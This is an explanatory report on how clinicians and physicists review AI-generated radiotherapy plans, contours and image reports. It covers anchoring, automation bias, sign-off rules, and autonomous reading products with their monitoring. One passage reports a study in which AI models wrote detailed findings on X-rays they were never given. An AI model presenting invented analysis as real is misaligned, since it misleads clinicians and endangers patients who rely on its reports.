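Court and colleagues report that the physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions, but the details in their paper don't clearly support this. The physicists reviewed the plans in two batches of ten, and the list of plans shows one wrong prescription in each batch. Four of the five physicists caught the first and three caught the second, which is a rate of 70%. The text, however, says that the second batch had two wrong prescriptions. The rate could then be 80%, but only if three physicists caught both and the other two caught one each. In either case, some physicists missed a contradiction between two numbers they had been given.

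The margins were much harder. Three of the five physicists checked them, a share that Court and colleagues say is in line with a professional survey. The table converts those three physicists' specificities into false alarms among the 16 plans with correct margins.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, of 4 | False alarms, of 16 | Specificity | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
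| A | 4 | 14 | 13% | 22% |
| B | 4 | 11 | 31% | 27% |
| C | 4 | 6 | 63% | 40% |
| D and E | 0 each | 0 each | Not meaningful | No flags |

Physicist A flagged 18 plans, and anyone who picked 18 at random would have a 63% chance of including all four faulty ones. For physicist B, who flagged 15, the chance is 28%. Only physicist C did clearly better than guessing, since random picks would have had about a 4% chance of doing as well.

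Even physicist C's false alarms would be a burden in a normal clinic, where wrong margins are presumably much rarer. If 10 plans in 1,000 had the wrong margin, this physicist would, at the same rates, flag all 10 and about 370 correct ones. Colleagues who kept finding nothing wrong in flagged plans would probably stop taking the flags seriously.

The false alarms came partly from how the physicists measured the margin. Two measured it by hand with the planning software's ruler, and the third rebuilt the margin in that software and compared it with the original. Different programs expand a target slightly differently, and Court and colleagues consider a disagreement of up to 1 mm normal. At the back of the prostate, the wrong margin was only 1 mm smaller than the correct one, so an ordinary difference between programs could look like the error. In the other directions the difference was 3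 mm, which should be easier to recognize as an error.

Court and colleagues tried two ways of making the error more obvious. In the second batch, the name of each target ended in either "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". Two physicists still missed the wrong margins, and the others still flagged plans labeled as having a standard margin. False alarms fell from 18 in the first batch to 13 in the second, but that could be due to practice or to the particular plans. The researchers hadn't told the physicists about the labels, and suggest that nobody expected to find such information in a name.

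The researchers then returned to the first ten plans and added a reference outline 5 mm outside the CTV. Specificity didn't improve, although in principle the outline makes the check easy, because a correct prostate target would extend 1 mm beyond it in most directions and a faulty one would lie 2 mm inside it all the way round. One physicist who had previously ignored margins started flagging them, but only after learning that wrong margins were an issue, so knowing what to look for may have mattered more than having the outline.

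### Good coverage of the wrong target

The plans with wrong margins still met their dose goals because the software measures coverage only on the target it is given. If the PTV is too small, the coverage figure doesn't include the tissue that was left out.

For example, a spherical prostate CTV of 50 cubic centimetres becomes a PTV of about 72 cubic centimetres with a 3 mm margin, or about 101 with a 6 mm margin. If the plan uses 3 mm when it should use 6 mm, more than a quarter of the tissue that should be in the target is outside it. The coverage figure won't change however little radiation that tissue gets.

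Targets outside the prostate also lost coverage in the prostate experiment. In the pelvic lymph nodes, 98% of the target was supposed to receive at least 44.65 gray. The median was 44.9 gray for the targets that the software used, but 41.8 gray for the targets with the correct margin. The seminal vesicles, two small glands behind the prostate, also fell below their goal. These shortfalls are in the safety margin, so the tissue inside it may still get its full dose on a day when everything lies exactly where the scan showed it. The danger is that the tissue gets too little dose when something moves, which the margin is meant to prevent.

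Another group, using different software, also found that plans can give good coverage of targets that reviewers judge unacceptable. Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, made two plans for each of 22 patients in Heidelberg, one automated and one by the clinic's usual method. Oncologists who didn't know which was which rated the target and the dose separately. They rated target coverage as good in all 22 automated plans and 19 of the usual ones, but they judged only ten of the automated targets good and two unacceptable. The automated CTVs were also smaller, with a median of 54.2 cubic centimetres compared with 68.3.

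A smaller target isn't necessarily worse. The clinic's doctors could use MRI or other scans for some patients, while the software had only the planning CT, and doctors disagree about where a prostate ends. Neugebauer and colleagues still warn that targets that are too small could leave tumour underdosed, and they want a doctor to review every automated target. They didn't plant errors, so their study gives no detection rate, but it suggests that oncologists will criticise a target when they have to rate it separately from the dose on a form.

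### Which errors a finished plan reveals

Reviewers tend to do best when two things in front of them disagree, such as a planned dose and a prescribed dose. They do worse when they have to measure something or judge anatomy, and worse still when the plan is internally consistent and the evidence of the error is outside it. The table compares physicists' results across the studies. None of the physicists had a checklist, and the rates come from different plans and reviewers, so small differences between rows mean little.

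| Error | What would reveal it | Detection | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned dose differs from prescription | Comparing two numbers | 92% | Gopan and colleagues, mock charts |
| Wrong prescription on the request form | Comparing two numbers | 7 of 10, going by the list of plans | Court and colleagues |
| Wrong PTV margin | Measuring in three dimensions, or seeing the request form | 12 of 20, with 31 false alarms | Court and colleagues |
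| Coverage doesn't match the intended target | Knowing the intention and the anatomy | 50% | Nealon and colleagues, checklist study |
| Dose scaled wrongly | Checking the dose level | 25% | Nealon and colleagues, checklist study |
| Slices missing from a contour | Looking through every slice | 0 of 3 | Nealon and colleagues, hazard tests |
| Plan built on the wrong CT scan | Checking which scan the doctor meant | 0% | Gopan and colleagues, mock charts |

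The wrongly scaled dose doesn't fit the pattern well, because most physicists missed it until a checklist reminded them to look, even though it shows in the plan's own figures. The missing slices were visible too. A physicist who signs a finished plan can therefore miss both errors that are on the screen and errors that aren't, and a hospital would need a different remedy for each. A reminder may be enough for the dose level, but it won't help with the CT scan unless the physicist can also find out which scan the doctor wanted.

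All these rates are rough. The automated-plan studies had between three and eight reviewers in most groups, and a handful of errors each. The software's developers ran these studies, so they had some interest in the results, though they published unflattering ones. The hazard tests included people from several hospitals and the resident study drew on several training programmes, but the experienced physicists in the other two studies all worked at MD Anderson. As of early October 2026, no other group appears to have published a similar test of finished, fully automated plans. Other staff might have caught some of these errors, since physicists' review is only one of several checks.

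In the prostate experiment, reviewers had to measure the margins, which is difficult. With the request form beside the written instructions, they could have compared the two documents instead, a kind of check that reviewers usually get right. Court and colleagues withheld the form because they assumed reviewers often wouldn't look at it, so their experiment can't show how many physicists would have noticed the error with the form available.

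## What happens when clinicians correct AI-drawn contours

A physicist reviewing a finished plan can approve it or send it back, while an oncologist reviewing a contour can also redraw part of it. To do that, the oncologist has to study the outline closely, and the department can later compare the result with the draft, so this kind of review seems safer. But a reviewer who stays too close to the draft (anchoring) removes only part of the error, and the record will still make it look as if a clinician found the problem and dealt with it.

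### How much of the error is left

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) measured how far 13 physicians at University Hospital Essen in Germany corrected faulty draft contours. The patients had bladder cancer, which is hard to target because the bladder fills and shifts even during a treatment session. The researchers used pairs of scans from online adaptive sessions, one taken before the team adapted the day's plan and one after. Each physician saw the target outlined on the first scan and had to correct a draft of the same target on the second.

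Two of the three drafting methods used deformable image registration, in which software warps one scan to fit another and moves the outline with it. AI-drawn outlines of the bladder and rectum guided the warping. The third method copied the target across without changing its shape. No AI system drew the target itself, so the results may not apply exactly to software that does.

Each physician corrected ten cases in each of three sessions, with up to 100 minutes per session. They saw every case once with each draft, in random order and without knowing which method had produced the draft. To check which contours were correct, the researchers picked 13 patches of the target's surface where the two warped drafts were more than 5 mm apart. All the patches were close to a landmark, such as the pubic bone, so the researchers could copy the correct position from the first scan.

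The worse of the two warped drafts was still worse after editing in 151 of the 169 comparisons, or 89.4% (95% confidence interval 83.7% to 93.6%). If the draft had no influence, this should have happened about half the time. The physicians made larger edits to the worse draft in 119 comparisons, so they often responded to its errors but didn't correct them enough.

On average, 70% of a draft's error remained after correction. A line that started 10 mm from the correct position would end up about 7 mm away. The best physician left 43% of the error, while another left it about as large as before. Physicians with at least two years of contouring experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less than the least experienced group.

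The researchers also combined all the physicians' corrected contours for each draft into a consensus. The consensus still contained about 62% of the error, which isn't clearly better than the average physician's contour. Asking a second or even a thirteenth person to correct the same draft may therefore add little, because they all start from the same wrong line.

The comparison is convincing because the same physician did better on the same anatomy when given a better draft. It doesn't show how well the physicians would have done with no draft, since nobody drew the target on a blank scan. The researchers also chose patches where at least one draft was badly wrong. On the rest of the surface, where the two warped drafts were typically only 1.8 mm apart, about 75% of the difference between them remained after correction.

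The remaining error also affected the dose. With a 3 mm safety margin and no correction, 38% of the patches of missed tissue, apparently five of 13, would have received less than 95% of the intended dose. After correction, the share fell to 23% with a 3 mm margin, 15% with 5 mm and 8% with 7 mm. Widening the margin from 3 to 7 mm helped about as much as the physicians' corrections. Guberina and colleagues conclude that the margin should allow for errors the reviewer misses, which gives up some of the margin reduction that daily adaptation is supposed to make possible.

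The harm to a patient could still be small. The missed tissue typically made up 1.4% of the target, and errors that fall in different places each day partly cancel out over a course of treatment. Partial correction may also be better than the usual alternative of treating the original target every day without redrawing it.

### Agreement and accuracy

Many studies of edited contours ask whether clinicians agree with each other, and usually measure this with the Dice score:

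Dice score = 2 × shared volume ÷ (first volume + second volume)

A score of 1 means the two contours are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. If two oncologists each outline 50 cubic centimetres of tissue and 42 of those are in both outlines, the score is 2 × 42 ÷ 100, or 0.84.

Agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the true prostate has a volume of 50 cubic centimetres and both oncologists, drawing by hand, include 46 of them plus 4 cubic centimetres of other tissue. Each has a Dice score of 0.92 against the truth. If their mistakes are in different places, they share only 42 cubic centimetres, so they score 0.84 against each other. If both instead start from a draft that leaves out 10 cubic centimetres at one end of the prostate but is otherwise perfect, and neither changes it, they make the same mistake. They then agree completely, with a score of 1, but their accuracy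 drops to 0.89.

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar. Two oncologists, each with over ten years of experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs of 15 patients by hand. Two months later, they corrected contours that a commercial program had drawn for the same patients. They did each task twice, at least two weeks apart. The researchers told them there were 30 patients so that the oncologists wouldn't expect to see the same scans again.

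The oncologists' agreement on the target rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the software, and each also became more consistent with their own earlier contours. To measure accuracy, the researchers added ten patients and compared the contours with a consensus drawn by a radiologist and two oncologists. The table gives the average Dice scores against that consensus.

| Structure | Software's draft | First oncologist, by hand | First oncologist, corrected draft | Second oncologist, by hand | Second oncologist, corrected draft |
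|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (CTV) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

For the target, correction closed about two-thirds of the gap between the draft and what each oncologist could do by hand. The remaining differences were small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.030 and 0.045). But when measured by the distance between the outlines' edges, the second oncologist's corrected targets were on average further from the consensus than the untouched drafts (11.8 mm compared with 9.7 mm). For the bladder, which has a clearer edge, the corrected contours were at least as good as the manual ones.

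These results come from two people and one program, and the manual work always came first. Expert consensus can also be wrong. But the same pattern appears outside medicine. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, a study of people labelling the grammar of sentences, describes earlier work in which editing a program's draft made annotators agree more. In its own experiment, annotations that started from a program's output were worse than those people made from scratch.

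Some contouring studies can't detect this problem. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a systematic review, includes a prostate study that analysed variation between two oncologists without a consensus contour for comparison. Such an analysis shows whether the software makes clinicians' contours more alike, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

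Agreement between clinicians is still useful. When the two oncologists in Iran drew the prostate by hand, the edges of their targets differed by about 16 mm on the same distance measure, so a patient's treatment could depend heavily on which of them drew it. When they corrected AI drafts instead, the difference fell to under 5 mm.

Drafts don't always make tumour targets more consistent, though. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted delineation for postoperative radiotherapy in patients with lung cancer*, a prospective multicentre study, software made contours of the heart, liver and spinal cord more consistent but made little difference to the target. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the oncologists changed the target more. *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer* likewise found no significant overall drop in variation, although clinicians differed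 less where they had disagreed most.

The evidence of anchoring is also mixed. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT*, four oncologists judged 96 pairs of contours, one of each pair drawn by hand and the other edited from an automatic draft. They accepted only the edited version in eight cases and only the manual one in four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a contour can be a few millimetres off and still be judged acceptable.

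### When a small error is good enough

An oncologist who leaves an error in a contour may have done so deliberately. Arjmandi and colleagues point out that clinicians may decide that a contour is good enough and that a more exact one wouldn't change the treatment. The Royal College of Radiologists similarly tells reviewers to make only the edits that would affect the plan. The final contour looks the same whether the oncologist accepted the error or missed it, but only one who noticed it can later explain why they left it. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest interviewing clinicians after they finish contouring to find out which happened.

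Their dose results support the clinicians less strongly than they seem to. For each oncologist, the researchers made new plans for nine patients using the manual, corrected and consensus contours. All the plans met the clinic's criteria, with no clinically significant differences between them. However, the researchers optimised each plan for its own set of contours and appear to have measured target coverage on that same set. A plan can cover the wrong target very well, as the prostate experiment with the wrong margins showed.

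The researchers also measured the dose that plans made for the consensus target would deliver to the other targets. The minimum dose received by 95% of the planning target was about 70 gray for the consensus. For the corrected contours, it averaged 59 gray for one oncologist and 67 for the other, and for the manual contours 46 and 57, with very large differences between patients. The corrected contours had higher doses than the manual ones, even though they were less accurate, because they tended to be too small in the middle of the prostate, so more of their volume lay inside the high-dose area.

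A more useful test would do the reverse, making a plan from the corrected contour and measuring the dose to the consensus target. That is closer to what happens to a patient when the oncologist signs a slightly wrong contour. The clinic also used four broad beams and margins of mostly 5 to 10 mm, which tolerate contour errors better than the tightly shaped doses of many newer treatments.

### What hospitals gain

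Correcting AI-drawn contours is usually much faster than drawing them by hand. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, clinicians took a median of 55 minutes to outline head and neck organs by hand and 17 minutes to review and adjust the software's version. Processing and importing the contours reduced the net saving to 28 minutes. Variation between clinicians fell, and differences in dose stayed within acceptable limits.

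Faster contouring does not necessarily mean that patients start treatment sooner. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation, commissioned by NHS England, of 626 patients in eight radiotherapy departments. It covered healthy organs but not tumours. Software cut the median contouring time from three days to less than one, but patients waited about as long for treatment, with a median of 17 days after their scan compared with 15 for manual contouring. Much of the time saved was lost because departments held review sessions at fixed times.

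The first reviewers said that 16% of the software's contour sets needed no edits, 64% needed minor edits, 16% moderate edits and 4% major edits. The form had no option for discarding a draft and starting again, so even unusable contours would have been counted as needing edits. Some departments had a second reviewer, who still wanted moderate or major edits in 13% of sets. The order of the steps suggests that the second reviewers saw contours a colleague had already corrected. If so, the first correction left a substantial fault in about one set in eight.

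The software also changed who reviewed the contours. Oncologists reviewed all the manual contours but did only 38% of the first reviews of AI-drawn ones. Dosimetrists did 43%, and radiographers, physicists and other practitioners did the rest. This gives overworked oncologists some relief, but it also means that the person who corrects the draft is often not the one who is finally responsible for it.

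As part of the same evaluation, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) at King's College London interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres. In *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, they found that staff in every professional group were enthusiastic about the software. Staff were glad not to have to draw the tedious first draft, and used the time to improve plans, contour tumours or develop their service. *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise*, which the university published in July 2026 to publicise the findings, emphasises that people still made the corrections and remained accountable.

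In these centres, oncologists signed off the contours and considered themselves accountable for them. Other staff left that accountability to the oncologists who would review the contours later. Each group could then rely on the other to find any remaining errors.

The staff thought human review was necessary because the software made crude mistakes. When patients lay face down, it sometimes swapped left and right or drew the top of the thigh bone as a little square outside the body. One oncologist estimated that about 2% of contours were so bad that it was better to start again. Baeza and colleagues argue that contours are easier to trust than other AI output because a clinician can judge them by looking. But a target that is 7 mm too small is harder to see than a thigh bone outside the body, and physicists in the hazard tests overlooked whole missing slices. The interviews can't show how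 many subtle errors staff missed, because staff could only describe the ones they noticed.

Enthusiasm for AI might make people correct it less. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking AI-generated labels outside medicine, those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Sceptics changed more labels that were already right but were more accurate overall.

A good counterargument is that oncologists corrected other people's drafts long before AI arrived. In *Validation of clinical acceptability of deep-learning-based automated segmentation of organs-at-risk*, oncologists who didn't know where each draft came from reported fewer significant edits to the software's contours than to those of human assistants. If reviewers correct only part of the error in any draft, a better draft will leave patients with a smaller error.

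A department can at least track whether its staff are editing less. *Detecting Automation Bias*, a conference poster by Doolan, compared contours before and after staff reviewed them and found that staff changed 13 of 14 structures less in routine work than when the department first tested the software. For the brain, three of four radiation therapists made fewer corrections. The edit records alone can't show why. In the ten days after Doolan presented the results, the average overlap between one therapist's contours and the software's drafts fell from 0.95 to 0.66. The therapist was changing more, but only a comparison with a reliable reference contour could show whether the changes were improvements.

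## Who signs an image report, and where no one does

AI can influence the written report on an X-ray or scan before the radiologist has opened the image. In a few settings, software now issues the report itself, and no individual signs it.

### From scan to signed report

Suppose a family doctor requests a chest X-ray for a woman with a persistent cough. A radiographer takes the image, which joins a list waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist reads the request, compares the image with any earlier ones, dictates the findings and signs the report. The family doctor must then read the report and act on it. In a hospital, a doctor on the ward or in the emergency department may interpret the image first. *Clinical Evaluation* (2025), an advice sheet from the British Institute of Radiology, accepts this if the hospital has trained and authorised that doctor.

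AI can be used at almost any point in producing an image report. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 69% of UK radiology departments were using AI tools in 2024. The tools haven't saved much work so far, with 56% of departments reporting no effect on workload and 37% reporting an increase.

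| What the AI does | What the signing radiologist sees, and when | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the worklist | An alert or a changed order, before opening the image | Radiologist |
| Flags findings | Marks on the image, sometimes with a score, before or during the reading | Radiologist |
| Acts as one of two readers | Often nothing until both readings are complete, then any disagreement | The human reader, or whoever settles the disagreement |
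| Drafts the report | Finished text beside the image, at the start of the reading | Radiologist |
| Reports alone | Nothing, because the image never reaches the radiologist | No individual |

When software sorts the reading list, the radiologist still signs every report, but the software influences how long each patient waits. If it misses a collapsed lung, other patients' X-rays may move ahead of that one without the radiologist knowing why, and the report on the collapsed lung could be correct but too late.

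Older flagging tools only mark a spot to look at, while newer ones also rate how suspicious it is. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software, explains this difference in a September 2026 post about its own product. A rating gives the radiologist more information than a mark alone, but it could also sway them more, especially if they see it before forming a view. The Royal College of Radiologists assumes in draft guidance that AI will often analyse images before the radiologist reports them.

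A drafted report probably changes the radiologist's job most, because the radiologist starts from finished sentences. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers First Read, an Aidoc product that writes preliminary text for chest X-rays. Breakthrough status gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development and faster review, but it doesn't allow the company to sell the product.

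A draft report that rules out a collapsed lung reads the same whether or not the software examined the edge of the lung. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* describes a Stanford study, not yet peer reviewed, in which AI models did well on medical image tests without receiving the images, and wrote detailed explanations of findings on the missing X-rays. A radiologist therefore can't treat a convincing draft as a sign that the software read the image properly, and has to examine the image as carefully as if there were no draft, which takes up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

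One product can be used in several of these ways. Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a vendor-supplied entry from March 2025, lists sorting mammograms by whether they need no reader, one reader or two; suggesting report text; and diagnosing without a radiologist. The software can also check a mammogram after the radiologist has called it normal or benign, and flag the case if it has very high confidence that the radiologist missed something. In this last use, the radiologist has to commit to a reading before seeing the software's findings.

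### The UK requires a person to interpret the image

IR(ME)R, the UK regulations that also govern radiotherapy, require a clinical evaluation of every medical exposure to ionising radiation. The employer must have a procedure for carrying out and recording it, such as University Hospitals Birmingham's *IR(ME)R Procedure 10* (2023). *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) defined clinical evaluation as "interpretation of the information resulting from an exposure, including the outcome and implications". Marking a shadow on a lung would not meet that definition, because someone also has to work out what the shadow means for the patient.

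The person who evaluates the image counts as an operator under the regulations, but doesn't have to be a radiologist. Many hospitals train radiographers to report images, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* apply to anyone who does so, whatever their profession. BIR advises hospitals to record who made the evaluation and where. The Society of Radiographers points out that IR(ME)R is criminal law, so a hospital that leaves images unevaluated risks prosecution as well as a claim for compensation.

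The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, guidance for organisations adopting AI in England, says that only suitably qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for a clinical evaluation, and that AI may support their decisions but can't replace them. The NHS last reviewed this guidance in January 2023, but later statements are consistent with it. In January 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists described autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", while noting that large UK trials were exploring it. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated in May 2026, tells care providers that AI can enhance human decision-making but not replace it.

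The legal rule, IR(ME)R, is narrower than these statements suggest because it covers only ionising radiation, and so excludes MRI, ultrasound and photographs of the eye. For those, professional standards and general care regulation create the expectation that a person will read the image. IR(ME)R also sets no minimum time for an evaluation, so a person can look at an X-ray for three seconds and sign the report.

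### US rules limit the reader and the product

The most detailed US rules on reading images cover mammography. Federal regulations (21 CFR 900.12) require an "interpreting physician" to interpret each mammogram and the written report to name that physician. The Mammography Quality Standards Act, the statute behind the rule, requires the physician to sign the report. The physician must give an overall assessment, from negative to highly suggestive of cancer, or record that the examination is incomplete.

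Physicians who interpret mammograms need a medical licence and specialist training. Before starting, they normally also have to interpret 240 examinations under supervision within six months, and they must read at least 960 every two years to stay qualified. The clinic has to audit their results at least once a year, comparing positive mammograms with pathology results. If software cleared a mammogram alone, there would be no physician to name in the report or include in the audit.

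This rule blocks a plan that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, put forward in 2026. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that Katz said AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation permitted it. According to Futurism, he suggested that radiologists would look only at the mammograms that AI flagged as abnormal. The law requires a physician to interpret the normal ones too. In response to Katz, Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, said that AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients.

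For other images, what the reader has to do depends on the product's intended use, the purpose for which its manufacturer may market it. The FDA reviews the evidence for that purpose. Under the FDA's regulation on triage software, for example, a product can alert doctors to urgent images but can't remove any from the reading queue. Software in the FDA's category for detecting suspicious areas supports a clinician's reading but does not replace a qualified radiologist's review. A company that wanted to sell the same algorithm to report normal X-rays without a radiologist would need a new authorisation, with evidence of how it performs on its own.

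A more capable model doesn't automatically get a wider role. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes software built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The software can find several kinds of chest abnormality, but the clearance Hall describes is for helping to detect and locate them.

A product's intended use restricts the company that sells it more than the doctor who uses it. The FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine, so doctors can use a cleared product in ways its label doesn't cover, though they may find it harder to defend a mistake. A hospital would be using its triage software this way if it stopped reading the X-rays the software ranked as low risk. The rules for mammography are stricter because they require the clinic to have a physician interpret every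 examination, whatever the product's label permits.

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for US radiologists, has long resisted autonomous reading. In 2020, the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the FDA asking it to hold off on a regulatory route for autonomous software that identifies normal examinations or rules out critical diseases, as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. The two societies argued that nobody had research-based criteria for ensuring that such software would work equally well at different hospitals. Their letter followed a two-day FDA workshop, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* (2020).

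The council of the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting. The version put to the council, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defines a qualified user as a licensed physician who could do the same reading without AI and can judge whether the software's output is valid. The user should also know when the software has run. A radiologist who sees no marks on an image needs to know whether the software found nothing or failed to process it.

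In the parameter, the ACR asks practices to document how users review each product's output and whether that output goes into the patient's record. The parameter also covers generative AI tools that the FDA doesn't currently regulate as medical devices. Those tools have no FDA-reviewed intended use, so the practice has to decide what the radiologist must check. The ACR describes its parameters as educational and doesn't intend them as a legal standard of care, so its definition of a qualified user is a professional expectation without the force of the mammography rule.

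### Reports without an individual signature

The first autonomous imaging product was IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. It checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff in a family doctor's clinic take the photographs. The software then gives an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the images.

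The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. Roughly one in eight patients with more than mild retinopathy would therefore be told to come back in a year. A second reader might catch some of those errors, but many people with diabetes never get an eye examination, and a clinic can offer this test without an eye specialist.

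The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, later renamed the product LumineticsCore. The FDA has since cleared competing systems, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. The clinician who orders the test is responsible for choosing a suitable patient and following up the result, but usually can't check the reading, so responsibility for its accuracy falls mainly on the manufacturer. Digital Diagnostics has publicly accepted liability for the software's errors when clinics use it as labelled. A family doctor would not normally meet the ACR's definition of a qualified user, which was written for radiology practices and assumes the user could do the reading alone.

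In 2022, the company Oxipit announced that its ChestLink software had EU clearance to read chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. ChestLink reports only the X-rays it classifies as free of abnormalities and sends the rest to a radiologist.

The clearance is a CE mark, which allows a manufacturer to sell a device in the EU for a stated purpose. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and works as claimed. The hospital decides whether to use it and for which patients, within national rules on who may report images. If the woman with the cough received a normal report from ChestLink, her doctor would have no radiologist to phone about it. The doctor would have to request a human reading or decide whether her symptoms justified another test. In the UK, a CE mark would not satisfy IR(ME)R, so a person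 would still have to evaluate the X-ray.

### AI in breast screening

European screening programmes usually have two people read each mammogram, and send disagreements to a third reader or a group discussion. If AI replaces the second reader, a radiologist still reads every mammogram, and a person still decides when the radiologist's reading differs from the software's result. But when both results are normal, the woman is cleared on one person's judgement instead of two people's.

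Vara already had a CE mark for breast-screening software before its latest certification, and its co-founder Stefan Bunk described that approval as a path for "AI as an independent reader", according to Femtech Insider. But a CE mark doesn't oblige a screening programme to accept software as a reader. The programme has to decide whether one person and one machine are enough. It is responsible for that decision, the radiologist for their own reading, and the manufacturer for the product's performance.

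Replacing the second reader with AI seems compatible with IR(ME)R, because a qualified person still evaluates every image. But double reading is a UK screening programme standard, so the programme would need to change its own rules first. US mammography rules require an interpreting physician but not a second reader, so there is usually no second signature for AI to replace.

In September 2026, Vara announced a CE mark for software that can report a screening mammogram as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes this as the first clearance of its kind. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram the software does not clear, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

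Vara estimates that around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, which makes it appealing to let software clear some of them. Reading 1,000 mammograms twice takes 2,000 readings. If the software cleared, for example, 500 of them and one radiologist read each of the others, radiologists would do only 500 readings. The actual number cleared depends on how cautiously the programme sets the software.

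Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, tracks each site's equipment, daily performance, cancer detection rate and the share of women called back for further tests. If any of these moves outside set limits, all the site's mammograms go back to radiologists. Vara presents this as the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

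Because ATMON monitors a whole site, it is better suited to finding a general failure than an error on one woman's mammogram. Suppose a site screens 1,000 women a month, six of whom have a cancer that a radiologist would find. If the software wrongly clears one of the six, the site finds five cancers that month, but the count could easily vary that much by chance. Some missed cancers come to light only when a woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. ATMON could respond much sooner if a new X-ray machine suddenly made the software call many more mammograms normal.

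Responsibility therefore moves from the reader of a mammogram to the people who run the system. The screening programme has to decide which women are eligible, what limits to set and who responds when the software crosses them. The manufacturer has to show that the software and its monitoring work. Vara doesn't expect programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately, and acknowledges that some screening guidelines don't yet permit it.

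### Proposals to change the UK rules

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices and set up the commission, summarises them in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). New AI models would first be used under close supervision and strict limits, and would get fuller authorisation once they had performed safely in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as hospitals used them.

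HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports a proposal that oversight of AI capable of autonomous decisions should "mirror" how health professionals are assessed. That might suit software that starts with supervised readings and gradually takes on normal cases. But a trainee radiologist can explain a reading and face a professional regulator, so a programme using software assessed this way would still need to name someone to answer for the reports.

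The commission also proposed sharing responsibility between manufacturers, health providers, professionals and regulators. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, contracts would state which risks the manufacturer and the provider each had to control. The aim is partly to avoid leaving frontline staff with "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The government has promised a formal response. The recommendations don't themselves change the IR(ME)R requirement for a person to evaluate each image.

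## What radiologists catch when the AI is wrong

Radiologists who have seen the software's output still sign most image reports. How well their sign-off protects patients depends on how often they notice errors in that output.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system, though the system didn't exist. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

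| Radiologists | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

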